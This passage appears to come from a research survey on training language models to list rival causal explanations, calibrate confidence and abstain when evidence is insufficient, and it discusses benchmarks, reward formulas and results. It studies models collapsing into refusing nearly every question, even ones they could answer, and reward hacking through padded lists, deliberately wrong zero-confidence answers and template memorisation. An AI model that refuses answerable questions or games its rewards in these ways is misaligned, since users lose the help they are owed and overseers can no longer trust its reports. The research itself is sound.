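About 85% of the test claims were invalid, so a model could be about 85% accurate by rejecting every claim. Jin and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of accepted claims that are valid) with recall (the share of valid claims that are accepted). Accepting every claim gives an F1 of 26%. GPT-4 scored 29%, and the best of the 17 models, a much smaller one called BART MNLI, scored 33%. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the scores are out of date.

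Fine-tuning on the Corr2Cause training questions raised the scores enormously. Jin and colleagues then made two changes to the test. They paraphrased the claims, and separately they renamed the variables by reversing the alphabet, so that A became Z and B became Y. Neither change affects the right answer. These are the F1 scores of four of the fine-tuned models:

| Fine-tuned model | Original test | Paraphrased claims | Renamed variables |
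|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large MNLI | 95% | 55% | 68% |
| GPT2-Large | 94% | 56% | 32% |
| LLaMA-7B | 92% | 56% | 54% |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 86% | 65% | 47% |

After the renaming, GPT2-Large did little better than a model that accepts every claim. The labels were correct, so they cannot explain the drop. A more likely cause is that the questions were too uniform. Every claim of a given kind had the same wording, and each set of six-variable correlations came with 90 claims. Jin and colleagues drew the larger test questions at random from the whole pool, so the training data probably included nearly every test question's correlations, paired with other claims.

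### What a simulator leaves out

A simulator gives the grader one true explanation. The grader also has to run the simulator with the alternative explanations to find out which of them would have produced the same evidence.

*Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, 2025) did this with short computer programs that contain a hidden number. A simpler program of the same kind multiplies its input by a hidden whole number from 1 to 6, divides the result by 6 and returns the remainder. The input 2 gave 4. What would the input 3 have given? The hidden number must be 2 or 5, since 2 × 2 = 4 and 2 × 5 = 10 both leave a remainder of 4. With the input 3, the program would return 0 if the hidden number is 2, and 3 if it is 5.

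In their reinforcement learning, a model earned the reward only if it gave the complete set of answers, here 0 and 3. The grader in *CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) also searches for every hidden state that fits, but it accepts an answer that matches any one of them, so "0" alone would get full marks. The two graders start from nearly the same information, but only the first rewards a model for reporting the rival explanation. The CauSim grader also stops searching after a fixed number of candidates, so on a large problem it could mark a correct answer wrong.

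In CauSim, a language model builds the simulator by writing a structural causal model as a Python program, adding one variable at a time and checking that the program still works. It can also turn existing knowledge, such as the NIH Stroke Scale (a points system for the severity of a stroke), into a program. The small model Qwen2.5-7B produced a correct program in 52 of 100 attempts when it worked step by step, and in 20 of 100 when it wrote everything at once. A faulty program still gives exact answers, but about the wrong system. To catch such errors, Astorga and colleagues compared the attempts with reference programs they had checked by hand.

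### What experts and model judges add

Experts can label real cases that no program captures. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues, 2025) collects four causal graphs from recent research. For a graph of Alzheimer's disease, five experts each drew their own version, and the final graph kept every link that at least two of them had drawn, even if the other three had left it out. The experts disagreed substantially.

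A grader that used only this final graph would penalise a model for raising a possibility that one specialist had endorsed. The five separate graphs would be more useful for training a model to report rivals, because the links on which they differ are good candidates for the list of rivals. A graph of bus delays in Sweden came closer to this, because experts specified some links that must exist and some that must not, which left the others open.

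Expert labels are slow to make. Two graphs of how COVID-19 affects the body took repeated sessions with 7 to 12 specialists. A model judge is far cheaper, and it can read ordinary prose, which a solver can't. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used o4-mini to look for errors in written reasoning about probabilities. One of the researchers checked 30 cases and agreed with o4-mini on 25. With such a small sample, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 66% to 93%.

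That may be good enough to compare two groups of answers if the judge errs equally often on both, but it doesn't always. In one training study, a model judge badly misgraded a control group. Using a judge's grades as a reward is riskier, because training reinforces whatever the judge wrongly accepts.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* that a language model should never decide whether a causal link exists. They found that such judgments are highly sensitive to the prompt and the quality of the text. A model judge might be safer if experts or a solver listed the explanations that fit the evidence, and the judge only matched a model's wording to that list.

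### Answers a model has already seen

A model can also do well on a test because the answers were in its training data, a problem called contamination. Many studies of causal discovery use a few well-known graphs from the 1990s that are easy to find online. Srivastava and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 had memorised them by showing it part of a graph and asking for the rest.

Asia is a small graph about lung disease. GPT-4 filled in the rest of the graph when given its name, a quarter of its variables and any links among those. Given the complete list of variables but no links, it reproduced every link in Asia and two other small graphs, Cancer and Earthquake. On larger graphs it often reproduced the variables but not the links.

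Some of this could be ordinary knowledge, since anyone who knows that smoking causes lung cancer can guess part of a graph about cancer. But GPT-4 also listed every variable in a large graph about monitoring hospital patients when given only the name "Alarm", which memory explains better than ordinary knowledge does.

On the four newer graphs, GPT-4 recovered none of the links when it had the variables but no links, and it scored close to zero on most of the other tests. Language models may still know something about these subjects, because with a different procedure, a method based on a language model scored an F1 of 54% on the Alzheimer's graph. The same method scored 93% on the Asia graph, so a researcher who tested it only on Asia would greatly overestimate how well it works on new science.

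Correct answers can also leak in through the prompt. Wu and colleagues showed that researchers can inflate a method's results by including true causal facts in the instructions.

Freshly generated problems prevent this kind of recall, and invented names also stop a model from relying on what it knows about the subject. But a test with invented names cannot measure the knowledge a model would need to think of rival explanations in a real case. New problems also don't prevent the failure of the fine-tuned models on Corr2Cause, where the test questions were new but followed a familiar template. A good generator has to vary the wording, names and structure as well as the numbers.

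### Learning a rule instead of a template

Later work suggests the fragility was avoidable. Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, led five models through the steps of a standard causal discovery algorithm, one question at a time. All five improved on Corr2Cause, and the results held up when the researchers renamed variables or paraphrased the text.

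Another approach, axiomatic training, teaches a model one causal rule through many examples. In *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training*, Vashishtha, Kumar and colleagues (2024) used the rule that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. They trained a tiny model from scratch on 175,000 yes-or-no questions about chains of three to six variables. When the training chains included some reversed arrows, the best version was right 76% of the time on harder chains of nine variables, with the sentences shuffled and some arrows reversed. A version trained only on chains without reversed arrows got 61%, compared with 50% for guessing. The tiny model did worse than GPT-4, which got 90%, but it had learned something more general than its examples.

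The researchers then taught the same rule to Llama 3 8B and tested it on Corr2Cause, which it had not trained on. Its F1 rose from 18% to 37%. Teaching it d-separation, the rule for reading independences off a graph, raised F1 only to 20%. That small gain matters for reporting rivals because d-separation determines which graphs fit a set of correlations, so it is the rule that would help most with listing the explanations that the evidence doesn't exclude.

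Reinforcement learning has produced wider gains. In the study with hidden numbers, the researchers compared it with supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's worked solutions. The table gives the share of questions on which Qwen2.5-7B found the complete set of answers:

| Test programs | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 14% | 59% | 68% |
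| Three hidden numbers | 18% | 23% | 36% |
| A new kind of loop | 3% | 2% | 8% |

Reinforcement learning on programs also improved the model's answers to word problems about everyday situations, while supervised fine-tuning did not. The trained model's success rate on the new loops was still very low, at 8%. A model judge's ratings suggested that it usually took the right approach to these loops but made calculation errors.

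Chen, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 3,500 causal questions. With GRPO, it reached 93.5% on a standard benchmark and did nearly as well when the questions no longer named the type of calculation required. They also removed two necessary facts from each question. The model recognised the gap 86.5% of the time, up from 52% before reinforcement learning, although the training had rewarded correct numerical answers.

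That result is encouraging, but the test made the task easier. The prompt specified which label to give if information was missing, and every question had information missing. A model that always gave that label would have scored 100%.

Lu and colleagues found narrower gains when they trained models of three sizes on probability questions about causal graphs, using an exact solver to supply the answers. Reinforcement learning beat supervised fine-tuning only for the two larger models, and only on questions about observations and interventions, not on questions about what would have happened otherwise. The smallest model, which had produced very few correct answers for training to reinforce, mostly stopped calculating and guessed.

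Research on reasoning in general also suggests caution. *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025) reports that GRPO improves performance on new tasks only when they overlap significantly with the training tasks. *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (2026) found that models often fail on rephrased or harder questions after reinforcement learning, and attributes this to rewards that depend mainly on the final answer and so reinforce lucky guesses.

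### From solvable problems to open ones

None of these results shows that training a model on solvable problems will make it better at open ones. CauSim comes closest. Astorga and colleagues trained a small model on systems with nonsense names and tested it on systems with medical names, where its accuracy rose from 18% to 31%. A model of similar size from a newer generation scored 40% without this training, and GPT-5.5 scored 61%. But the prompt described the whole medical system, so the model never had to propose a cause that the prompt didn't mention.

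Solvable problems can teach a model to check whether an explanation fits, and the gains on new programs and word problems suggest that some of this skill carries over. But puzzles don't supply the knowledge needed to think of an explanation. A model might learn from puzzles to keep looking after it finds one answer, which could help anywhere, but it could also learn to assume that every question comes with a complete list of possibilities.

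Accident cases like those in HypoArena could test whether training on puzzles transfers to accidents. Researchers could train one copy of a model on puzzles, leave another untrained, and compare how often each includes the established cause in a list of the same length. The accidents would have to be more recent than the model's training data, or the model might remember the cause.

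## Training models to give several explanations instead of one

Most reinforcement learning scores one answer at a time, even when a solver or an expert could supply several that fit. One way to train a model to list several answers is to change what is rewarded. Researchers have tried rewarding the list itself, variety among hypotheses, and the reasoning that leads to an answer.

### Why scoring one answer narrows the output

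A model rewarded for giving one correct answer gets the highest average reward by always giving the most likely one. In the earlier example, where the recorded diagnosis was appendicitis in 60% of cases and a kidney stone in 40%, that answer is appendicitis. Training shifts the model toward it gradually, because an answer becomes more common when its average reward is above the model's current average. If the model answers appendicitis 60% of the time and kidney stone otherwise, its average reward is 0.52, so appendicitis (0.60) becomes more common and kidney stone (0.40) less common. Once the model answers appendicitis 90% of the time, its average is 0.58, and kidney stone is even further below it.

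When the checker accepts several answers, the reward alone doesn't preserve the model's spread across them. Dymetman shows that a penalty for moving away from the starting model could, in theory, preserve it by removing the invalid answers and keeping the original odds among the valid ones. But real models usually can't match that ideal exactly, and weakening the penalty then pushes them towards fewer and fewer valid answers.

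*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) found that RLVR substantially reduced the variety of correct solutions at three model sizes, on tasks from coding to constrained planning. Adding a technique called mode replay raised both variety and accuracy, so the loss of variety is not simply a consequence of higher accuracy.

### Rewarding a list

One remedy is to score several separate replies together. *Poly-EPO* (2026) does this with set reinforcement learning, in which all the replies in a set share one reward. But each reply may still contain only one explanation, so a user who asks once would see only that one.

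Puri and colleagues instead train a model to write $K$ different answers in one reply. The reward is the number that appear in the answer key $Y^*$:

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[a_i \in Y^*].$$

The bracket counts as 1 if answer $a_i$ is in the key and 0 if it isn't. A reply that repeats an answer earns nothing. In a second version, the model also states a confidence $q_i$ for each answer, and the reward becomes

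$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[a_i \in Y^*] \;-\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(q_i - \mathbf{1}[a_i \in Y^*]\right)^2.$$

The subtracted term is a multi-answer Brier score. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means a model gets the best expected score by stating its true probability.

Suppose the model answers tuberculosis (0.4), pneumonia (0.3) and bronchitis (0.3), and only tuberculosis is in the answer key. The squared errors are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.09, which average 0.18. One answer is correct, so the reward is 1 − 0.18 = 0.82.

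With one answer and one correct diagnosis, the formula reduces to the reward used in RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which some of the same researchers introduced in 2025. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model gives $p$ as its confidence, the expected penalty is $p(1-p)$ and the expected reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. In the earlier example, the expected reward is 0.36 for naming appendicitis and 0.16 for naming a kidney stone, so a model trained with RLCR would answer appendicitis with 60% confidence and not mention the kidney stone. Under the two-answer formula, listing both diagnoses, at 60% and 40%, has an expected reward of 0.76.

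### Results on medicine, trivia and coding

Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to give three answers to each problem in three tasks. In the medical task, the answer key lists every plausible diagnosis for a patient. The trivia questions have one correct answer, but the researchers removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to find it. In the coding task, the model writes short programs, and two programs count as different if their syntax differs.

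For comparison, they took three separate samples from models trained to give one answer, and also asked those models for a list. "List" is the score for correct answers per list, and "top" is the accuracy of a single answer:

| Training and prompt | Medical: list | Medical: top | Trivia: list | Trivia: top | Coding: list | Coding: top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, sampled three times | 0.62 | 50% | 0.17 | 19% | 0.98 | 29% |
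| One answer, then asked for a list | 0.67 | 42% | 0.23 | 17% | 0.95 | 35% |
| List | 0.79 | 42% | 0.27 | 19% | 1.35 | 49% |
| RLCR, sampled three times | 0.65 | 55% | 0.22 | 17% | 0.89 | 27% |
| RLCR, then asked for a list | 0.49 | 32% | 0.23 | 17% | 0.92 | 35% |
| List with confidences | 0.77 | 43% | 0.27 | 19% | 1.38 | 48% |

Training on lists gave the best list scores on all three tasks. One medical list also used about 57% as many tokens as three separate answers. Out of 30 answers to a medical question, the list-trained model gave about eight different diagnoses and the single-answer model about four.

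Puri and colleagues define "coverage", their list score, both as the number of correct answers and as the fraction of the three answers that are correct. Neither definition measures the share of the admissible set that a model found. The coding scores must be counts because they exceed 1, but the unit of the medical scores is unclear. Comparing rows is therefore safer than relying on the absolute medical scores.

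The coding gains are also weak evidence about rival explanations. In one example, two of the three "different" programs convert both numbers to text and compare the lengths, and differ only in that one uses extra variables. All three programs can also be right at once, whereas a patient's fever may have only one cause.

### When a better list has a worse first answer

On medical diagnosis, the list score rose from 0.62 to 0.79, but the accuracy of the top answer fell from 50% to 42%, so a doctor who reads only the first diagnosis would be worse off. The two accuracy figures are measured slightly differently, because the list-trained model's top answer is the first on its list, while the single-answer model's is picked at random from its three samples.

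The new reward may not be the main cause of the fall, because the single-answer model also dropped to 42% when asked for a list, even though it had no list training. Still, the reward does not depend on the order of the answers, so it does not encourage the model to put the best one first.

The accuracy of the top answer held steady on trivia and rose on coding, so improving the list doesn't have to make the first answer worse. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trains a model to produce a set of candidate solutions, and rewards the set if any of them is correct. The model then reads the candidates and writes a final answer, which earns a separate reward if it is correct. A model writing a diagnostic report could likewise list the rival explanations before choosing the one it favours.

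### Confidence in what is not on the list

Adding the confidence term made the stated probabilities more accurate. Puri and colleagues measured this with expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. For the first answer on each list, the error fell from 0.16 to 0.01 on medicine, from 0.54 to 0.37 on coding and from 0.38 to 0.31 on trivia.

But single-answer RLCR had an error of only 0.13 on trivia. The list-trained model's confidences tended to add up to 1, although the right answer was on its list less than 30% of the time. It should have left about 70% for answers it hadn't listed. The rules allowed this, since they cancelled the reward only if the total went above 1, but the model did not learn to do it.

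### What a fixed length leaves out

The number of answers is set in advance, so the model never has to work out how many explanations remain possible. For one patient in the study who was coughing up blood, the answer key contained nine diagnoses. The model listed pulmonary embolism, pneumonia and tuberculosis, and the last two were in the key, so the list's validity was 67% but its coverage was 22%. Even if all three had been correct, coverage would have been only 33%.

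Puri and colleagues also trained separate models to give two, three, four and five diagnoses. Longer lists contained more correct diagnoses, but the share that were correct fell from 78% with two diagnoses to 62% with five. None of these models could shorten its list for a patient with only one plausible diagnosis.

A model with too few good answers has to fill the remaining places, and weak answers given low confidence add little to its penalty. A wrong answer with 5% confidence adds 0.05² / 3, or about 0.0008. The reader gets a longer list that doesn't clearly separate serious possibilities from filler.

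### What a variable-length reward would have to penalise

Puri and colleagues did not test lists of variable length, so what follows is an analysis of the incentives and not an experimental result.

If the model could choose $K$, the existing formula would reward it for padding its list. Suppose it added three absurd diagnoses, each with zero confidence, to the list that earned 0.82. The squared errors would still total 0.54, but they would be averaged over six answers, so the penalty would fall from 0.18 to 0.09 and the reward would rise to 0.91. Adding up the errors instead of averaging them would remove this gain, but the absurd answers still would not be penalized. Rewarding the share of correct answers would encourage the model to give too few, because a single safe answer would earn the full reward.

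A better reward would charge for each bad entry:

$$R = v - c\,w.$$

In this formula, $v$ is the number of different explanations that fit, $w$ is the number of entries that don't fit or repeat another, and $c$ is the penalty for each such entry. Each missed explanation lowers $v$, and therefore the score, by one. With a penalty of 0.25, listing all six combinations of fruit for the $10 bag scores 6 points and listing only three scores 3. Adding "seven apples and two oranges" as a seventh entry to the full list lowers the score to 5.75.

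The charge also determines how sure a model should be before it adds an entry. If an explanation has probability $p$ of fitting, including it pays when $p > c(1-p)$, or

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

A charge of 0.25 sets the bar at 20%, and a charge of 1 sets it at 50%.

This $p$ is the probability that the explanation fits the evidence, not that it is true. A kidney stone may fit a patient's symptoms and still have only a 10% chance of being the cause. If the answer key contained only the recorded diagnosis, a penalty of 0.25 would teach the model to leave the kidney stone out. The key therefore has to contain every explanation that fits. A solver can produce such a key for a puzzle, but nobody can guarantee that a list of explanations for a patient's symptoms is complete.

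The model should also report the probability that its list is complete, which a Brier term could score. This term would penalise a mistake like the one in the *HypoSpace* experiment, where GPT-4o found nine of 40 rules and reported that it had found them all.

A related experiment shows that padding is a problem in practice. In *Procedure without Judgment*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to name the facts that made a security program allow or block a request. These facts are joint reasons for one decision, not rival explanations, but the model still has to decide how many to list. An exact checker had access to every minimal set of facts.

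The first reward function gave too much credit for including enough facts and penalized extra ones too little. Within 25 training steps, the reward rose slightly, but the share of exactly right answers fell from 58% to 33% and the average number of extra facts rose from 0.5 to 2.

Arunkumar and colleagues then added a penalty for each surplus fact and made half the reward depend on getting the answer exactly right. On new cases, the share of exact answers rose from 53% to 56%, a difference that could easily be chance. In a second run with the same reward, it dropped to 6%. Penalizing surplus facts can therefore remove the incentive to include them without teaching the model which facts belong in the answer.

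### Training on variety without an answer key

He and colleagues, whose *GEAR* measures score hypotheses on whether they fit and how much their predictions differ, also used those measures for training. They applied Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which shows a model pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Their pairs came from the hypotheses that nine models had already written for the *GEAR* puzzles, and a program chose the winner of each pair:

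- If only one hypothesis was a program that could be read and run, it won.
- If both could run but only one fitted the observations, that one won.
- If both fitted, the winner was the one with the higher average score for generalizability and for the diversity it added to up to two earlier hypotheses.

One version of the training used equal numbers of each kind of pair. Another used a curriculum that shifted the mixture towards whichever kind the model was currently learning fastest. The researchers then asked for three hypotheses on each held-out puzzle. Diversity here is $\beta$, the average difference between the predictions of the hypotheses that fit:

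| Model | Training | Hypotheses that fit | Diversity ($\beta$) | Correct within three tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 0.2% | 0.00 | 0.4% |
| | Equal mixture | 1.4% | 0.00 | 4.9% |
| | Curriculum | 2.0% | 0.20 | 6.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 3.7% | 0.03 | 6.8% |
| | Equal mixture | 4.2% | 0.04 | 7.7% |
| | Curriculum | 4.1% | 0.07 | 9.5% |
| NextCoder 7B | None | 1.3% | 0.14 | 5.5% |
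| | Equal mixture | 2.8% | 0.08 | 7.4% |
| | Curriculum | 3.0% | 0.18 | 9.2% |

The curriculum used no answer key and gave every model its best accuracy, but at least 96% of the hypotheses still didn't fit the observations. Much of Llama's improvement came from learning the required format, since the share of its answers in that format rose from 15% to 97%. The test puzzles were new, but they came from the same four collections as the training puzzles, so the results show little about transfer to other kinds of problem.

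Rewarding diversity also seems unlikely to have caused the gains in accuracy. When He and colleagues trained only on the third kind of pair, Qwen and NextCoder did slightly worse than with no training. Training only on pairs that tested fit raised Qwen to 8.6% and NextCoder to 8.0%, most of the way to the curriculum's results. The diversity scores are hard to interpret because so few hypotheses fitted. NextCoder's highest diversity score, 0.22, came from training on format alone.

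### Rewarding how a model reaches its answer

A third approach still trains the model to give one answer, but rewards the reasoning as well as the answer. *CEDAR-GRPO* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026) averages three scores. The first is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The second is the share of details in the evidence that the reasoning connects to the chosen explanation. The third is 1 if the reasoning goes from evidence to explanation, 0 if it goes the other way and 0.5 if it is mixed. A program checks the answer, and a model judge gives the other two scores.

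In one test question, Brad gazes into a fountain and then walks away whistling happily, and the model must choose whether he wished on a shooting star or with a penny. A model trained only on correctness chose the star, and its explanation added a reflection in the water that wasn't in the question. The model trained with all three scores chose the penny, with the explanation that people throw coins into fountains.

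Salimi and colleagues trained four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on puzzles and everyday causal questions, then tested them on 11 other tasks, including medical questions and software debugging. All four did better on every task than they had before training, by 7.4 percentage points on average. They also beat versions trained only on correct answers, by 2.7 points. For two of the models, the researchers ran further comparisons:

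| Training | Qwen3-4B: average change | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B: average change |
|---|---|---|
| All three scores | +8.2 points | +7.3 points |
| Correct answers only | +5.9 points | +3.8 points |
| Imitating worked solutions to the same tasks | −0.4 points | −0.4 points |
| Correct answers on general reasoning tasks | −0.8 points | −1.7 points |

This is better evidence of transfer than the *GEAR* experiment, because the test tasks differ in both subject and format. Much of the gain comes from rewarding correct answers to questions about explanations. The largest improvement was 30.8 points, on murder mysteries, but rewarding correct answers alone produced 30.0 of those points.

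The DeepSeek model's written reasoning also changed. Another model judge counted how often each reply explored several candidate explanations. The average was 1.22 times per reply before training, 1.16 after training on correct answers only, and 1.53 after training on all three scores. The average number of alternatives the model ruled out with a reason rose from 0.79 to 1.29 per reply. Longer replies could explain part of the increase. Salimi and colleagues also warn of circularity, because model judges supplied both the training scores and the measurements of reasoning.

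The score for direction could discourage a useful habit. Under the judge's instructions, assuming an explanation and checking whether it predicts the evidence counts as a flaw. But a model has to do this for each of two rival explanations to tell them apart, and agents in the gene network experiments did this step badly. A model that wrote "a kidney stone would usually put blood in the urine, and there is none" would be reasoning well, but a strict judge might mark it down.

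### Whether any of them rewards a complete list

The three methods reward different things:

| Method | What earns a higher reward | Effect of leaving out an explanation that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-answer reinforcement learning | More correct answers among a fixed number | Lower reward, but only if a wrong answer takes its place |
| *GEAR* preference training | A hypothesis that fits and predicts something new | None |
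| CEDAR-GRPO | One correct answer, with reasoning that covers the evidence | None |

Only multi-answer reinforcement learning gives a model any incentive to list all the admissible explanations, and that incentive stops at $K$ answers. If $K$ is at least the size of the admissible set, the best policy lists every admissible explanation, but it must also fill any remaining places with wrong ones.

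For programs with hidden numbers, Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues rewarded a model only if it gave the whole set of possible answers. That works when sets are small. But suppose six explanations fit and a model has an even chance of finding each one, independently of the others. On average, it would find all six in one reply out of 64. A group of eight replies would have an 88% chance of containing no complete list, and then GRPO would have nothing to reinforce. The reward $v - c\,w$ would still rank a list of five of them above a list of two, so the model could improve before it produced a complete list.

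## Training models to say that the evidence is insufficient, and why

Rewarding lists of explanations doesn't teach a model to say when a question is open. A simple reward can make abstaining worthwhile by giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer.

### When abstaining pays

If a model has probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p - \lambda(1-p)$ on average. This is more than 0 only when

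$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda},$$

a threshold known as Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. Ordinary RLVR sets λ to 0, so any guess with some chance of being right is worth making. Between two evenly matched rivals $p$ is one half, so abstaining pays only if λ is greater than 1. For the feverish patient with a 60% chance of appendicitis, λ would have to exceed 1.5.

The rule rewards a model for abstaining when its confidence is low, not when the evidence leaves the question open. If the shopper's habits justify 95% confidence in ten apples, abstaining has a higher expected score than answering only if λ exceeds 19, even though the receipt still fits six combinations.

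### How training can end in constant refusal

An ideal agent would apply the threshold to each question separately. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that reinforcement learning can instead teach a model to refuse every question.

One of their simulations has two equally common kinds of question. The model is right 90% of the time on the easy kind and 20% on the hard kind, and the penalty for a wrong answer, λ, is 4.5. Answering an easy question earns 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.45 on average, and answering a hard one earns 0.2 − 3.6 = −3.4. The best policy is to answer the easy questions and refuse the hard ones. Refusing everything is also better than answering everything, because it earns 0 per question instead of about −1.5.

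Training can get stuck there because the tendency to refuse is partly shared across questions. Large losses on hard questions make the model refuse more often on easy questions too. To recover, it would have to learn from the easy questions that answering earns reward. But that learning signal is proportional to $a(1-a)$, where $a$ is the probability of answering. As $a$ falls from 0.5 to 0.001, this factor falls from 0.25 to about 0.001, so the signal becomes about 250 times weaker.

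Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which should pull the model back towards answering. Che and colleagues prove that this pull contains the same factor, so it fades at the same time. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from −1.5 towards 0, which looks like progress on the training curve.

GRPO adds another problem, because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose seven of eight replies abstain and the other is wrong. The wrong reply's advantage is

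$$\frac{-\lambda + \lambda/8}{\lambda\sqrt{7}/8} = -\sqrt{7} \approx -2.65,$$

whatever the value of λ. A lone correct reply gets +2.65. Once answers are rare, every penalty therefore acts like a penalty of 1, and the threshold becomes 50%. A developer might choose a λ of 4.5 so that the model abstains when appendicitis is only 60% likely, but GRPO would then push it to name appendicitis.

Che and colleagues also produced the collapse in real models, using a version of reinforcement learning without that division. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on trivia questions, and it had to use its first token to choose whether to answer or refuse. On 500 questions that it could answer well, its median probability of answering fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps, in all three runs. When they forced it to answer those questions, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time.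 The collapse did not happen when they removed the reward signal from the hard questions. A 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as fast in a single run and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) varied the penalty for wrong answers, λ, on grade-school maths problems. Their model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered, so answering and abstaining would earn the same average reward at λ = 0.701 / 0.299 = 2.34. At a quarter of this break-even penalty, the trained model abstained on 1% to 3% of new problems. At four times the break-even penalty, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

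At 1.25 times the break-even penalty, the model still answered 94% of the problems, because training had raised its accuracy above the 75% needed for answering to earn more reward on average than abstaining. It abstained on 11% of the problems it had earlier solved in five or fewer of eight attempts, and on 1% of the rest. The penalty can therefore produce some selective abstention, but each setting had only one or two runs, and a badly chosen λ had nearly the same effect on every problem.

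### Adjusting the reward to prevent collapse

Che and colleagues' repair is to take abstention out of training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence $c$. After training, software withholds any answer whose confidence is below the threshold. The reward is

$$\alpha\,Y + 1 - (Y-c)^2,$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The weight α has to be large enough to make accuracy worthwhile. With α at 0, a model that is right 30% of the time earns 0.79 on average by reporting 30%, but it could earn 1 by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. An α above 1 means that greater accuracy always pays. RLCR, from the previous section, is the case where α equals 1, apart from a constant.

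With α at 2, the share of easy questions on which the 1.5-billion-parameter model's confidence passed the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%. In these experiments, a simple classifier read the confidence from the model's internal state, so the results do not show that the model would write an accurate number in its reply. A reader also could not tell from the number which explanations remain.

Other methods keep abstention as an option but vary the reward for it. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains search agents with a higher reward for refusing questions they are unlikely to answer correctly. It lowers that reward when a batch contains more refusals than expected.

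*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a λ of 1 and uses GRPO's groups of eight replies to estimate how hard each question is. If $\hat p$ is the share of attempted answers that are correct, TIAR adds $1-2\hat p$ to the advantage of each abstention. With one correct reply, three wrong ones and four abstentions, $\hat p$ is 0.25 and the addition is 0.5. An earlier version changed the reward itself. This also shifted the group's average and weakened the signal from correct answers, and accuracy fell by 0.76 percentage points.

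The researchers trained two 8-billion-parameter models on 656 factual questions and tested them on AbstentionBench, a collection of questions that models should sometimes decline. They compared TIAR with two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, preference training and the same reinforcement learning without the adjustment. These are F1 scores for abstaining on one dataset from each of six categories:

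| Reason to abstain | Llama 3.1 8B: fixed reward | Llama 3.1 8B: TIAR | Qwen3-8B: fixed reward | Qwen3-8B: TIAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | 95.8 | 97.9 | 85.2 | 79.3 |
| Unclear intent | 84.5 | 84.6 | 90.8 | 91.2 |
| Out-of-date knowledge | 74.7 | 74.5 | 81.1 | 80.4 |
| Missing context | 78.9 | 77.6 | 92.9 | 94.0 |
| False premise | 58.0 | 58.2 | 79.1 | 79.7 |
| Subjective question | 74.8 | 76.2 | 86.7 | 87.2 |

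Most of the differences are tiny, and each result comes from a single training run. Across the full benchmark, TIAR had a higher F1 than the fixed reward on 17 of 31 datasets, which is close to chance. According to the abstract, TIAR has the best F1 in five of the six categories, but on the datasets in the table it beats all four alternatives outright on only one dataset for Llama and two for Qwen.

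TIAR also does little when two rivals are evenly matched, because $\hat p$ then averages one half and the adjustment averages zero. If the model always names appendicitis in cases where it is 60% likely, the average adjustment is −0.2, which discourages abstaining. All 656 training questions had a recorded answer, so the model was learning the limits of its own knowledge. Che and colleagues suggest that methods of this kind avoid collapse because GRPO's distortion has no effect when λ is 1, as it is in these methods, and because answering may not lose points on average in their training data.

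### Rewarding a model for naming what is missing

A reward can depend on whether the question has an answer, rather than on the model's chance of being right. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) use this approach in *Abstain-R1* and give extra reward when the model correctly explains what is missing. One of their questions gives an equation for $x$ and asks for $x^2 + y$. The model should point out that $y$ is undefined.

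| Question | Reply | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Correct answer | 1 |
| | Wrong answer | 0 |
| | "I don't know" | −1 |
| Unanswerable | Any answer | 0 |
| | "I don't know", with the wrong gap or none | 0.3 |
| | "I don't know", with the right gap | 1 |

Every reply in the right format earns one more point, which doesn't affect the comparison. Suppose a model isn't sure whether a question is answerable, and would have a 50% chance of answering correctly if it is. If the model can't say what is missing, abstaining has the higher expected reward only when the model is at least 83% sure that the question is unanswerable. If it can say what is missing, 60% is enough. The reward therefore gives the model more incentive to abstain when it can explain why.

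Liang and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and fine-tuned it on 4,600 examples with reasoning written by a larger model. They then used GRPO on a set of maths problems, about 30% of them unanswerable. A small model judge compared each stated gap with a reference answer during training, and a stronger judge did so in the test, which had about 2,900 questions:

| Version | Abstains on unanswerable questions | Abstains and names the gap | Correct on answerable questions | False abstention |
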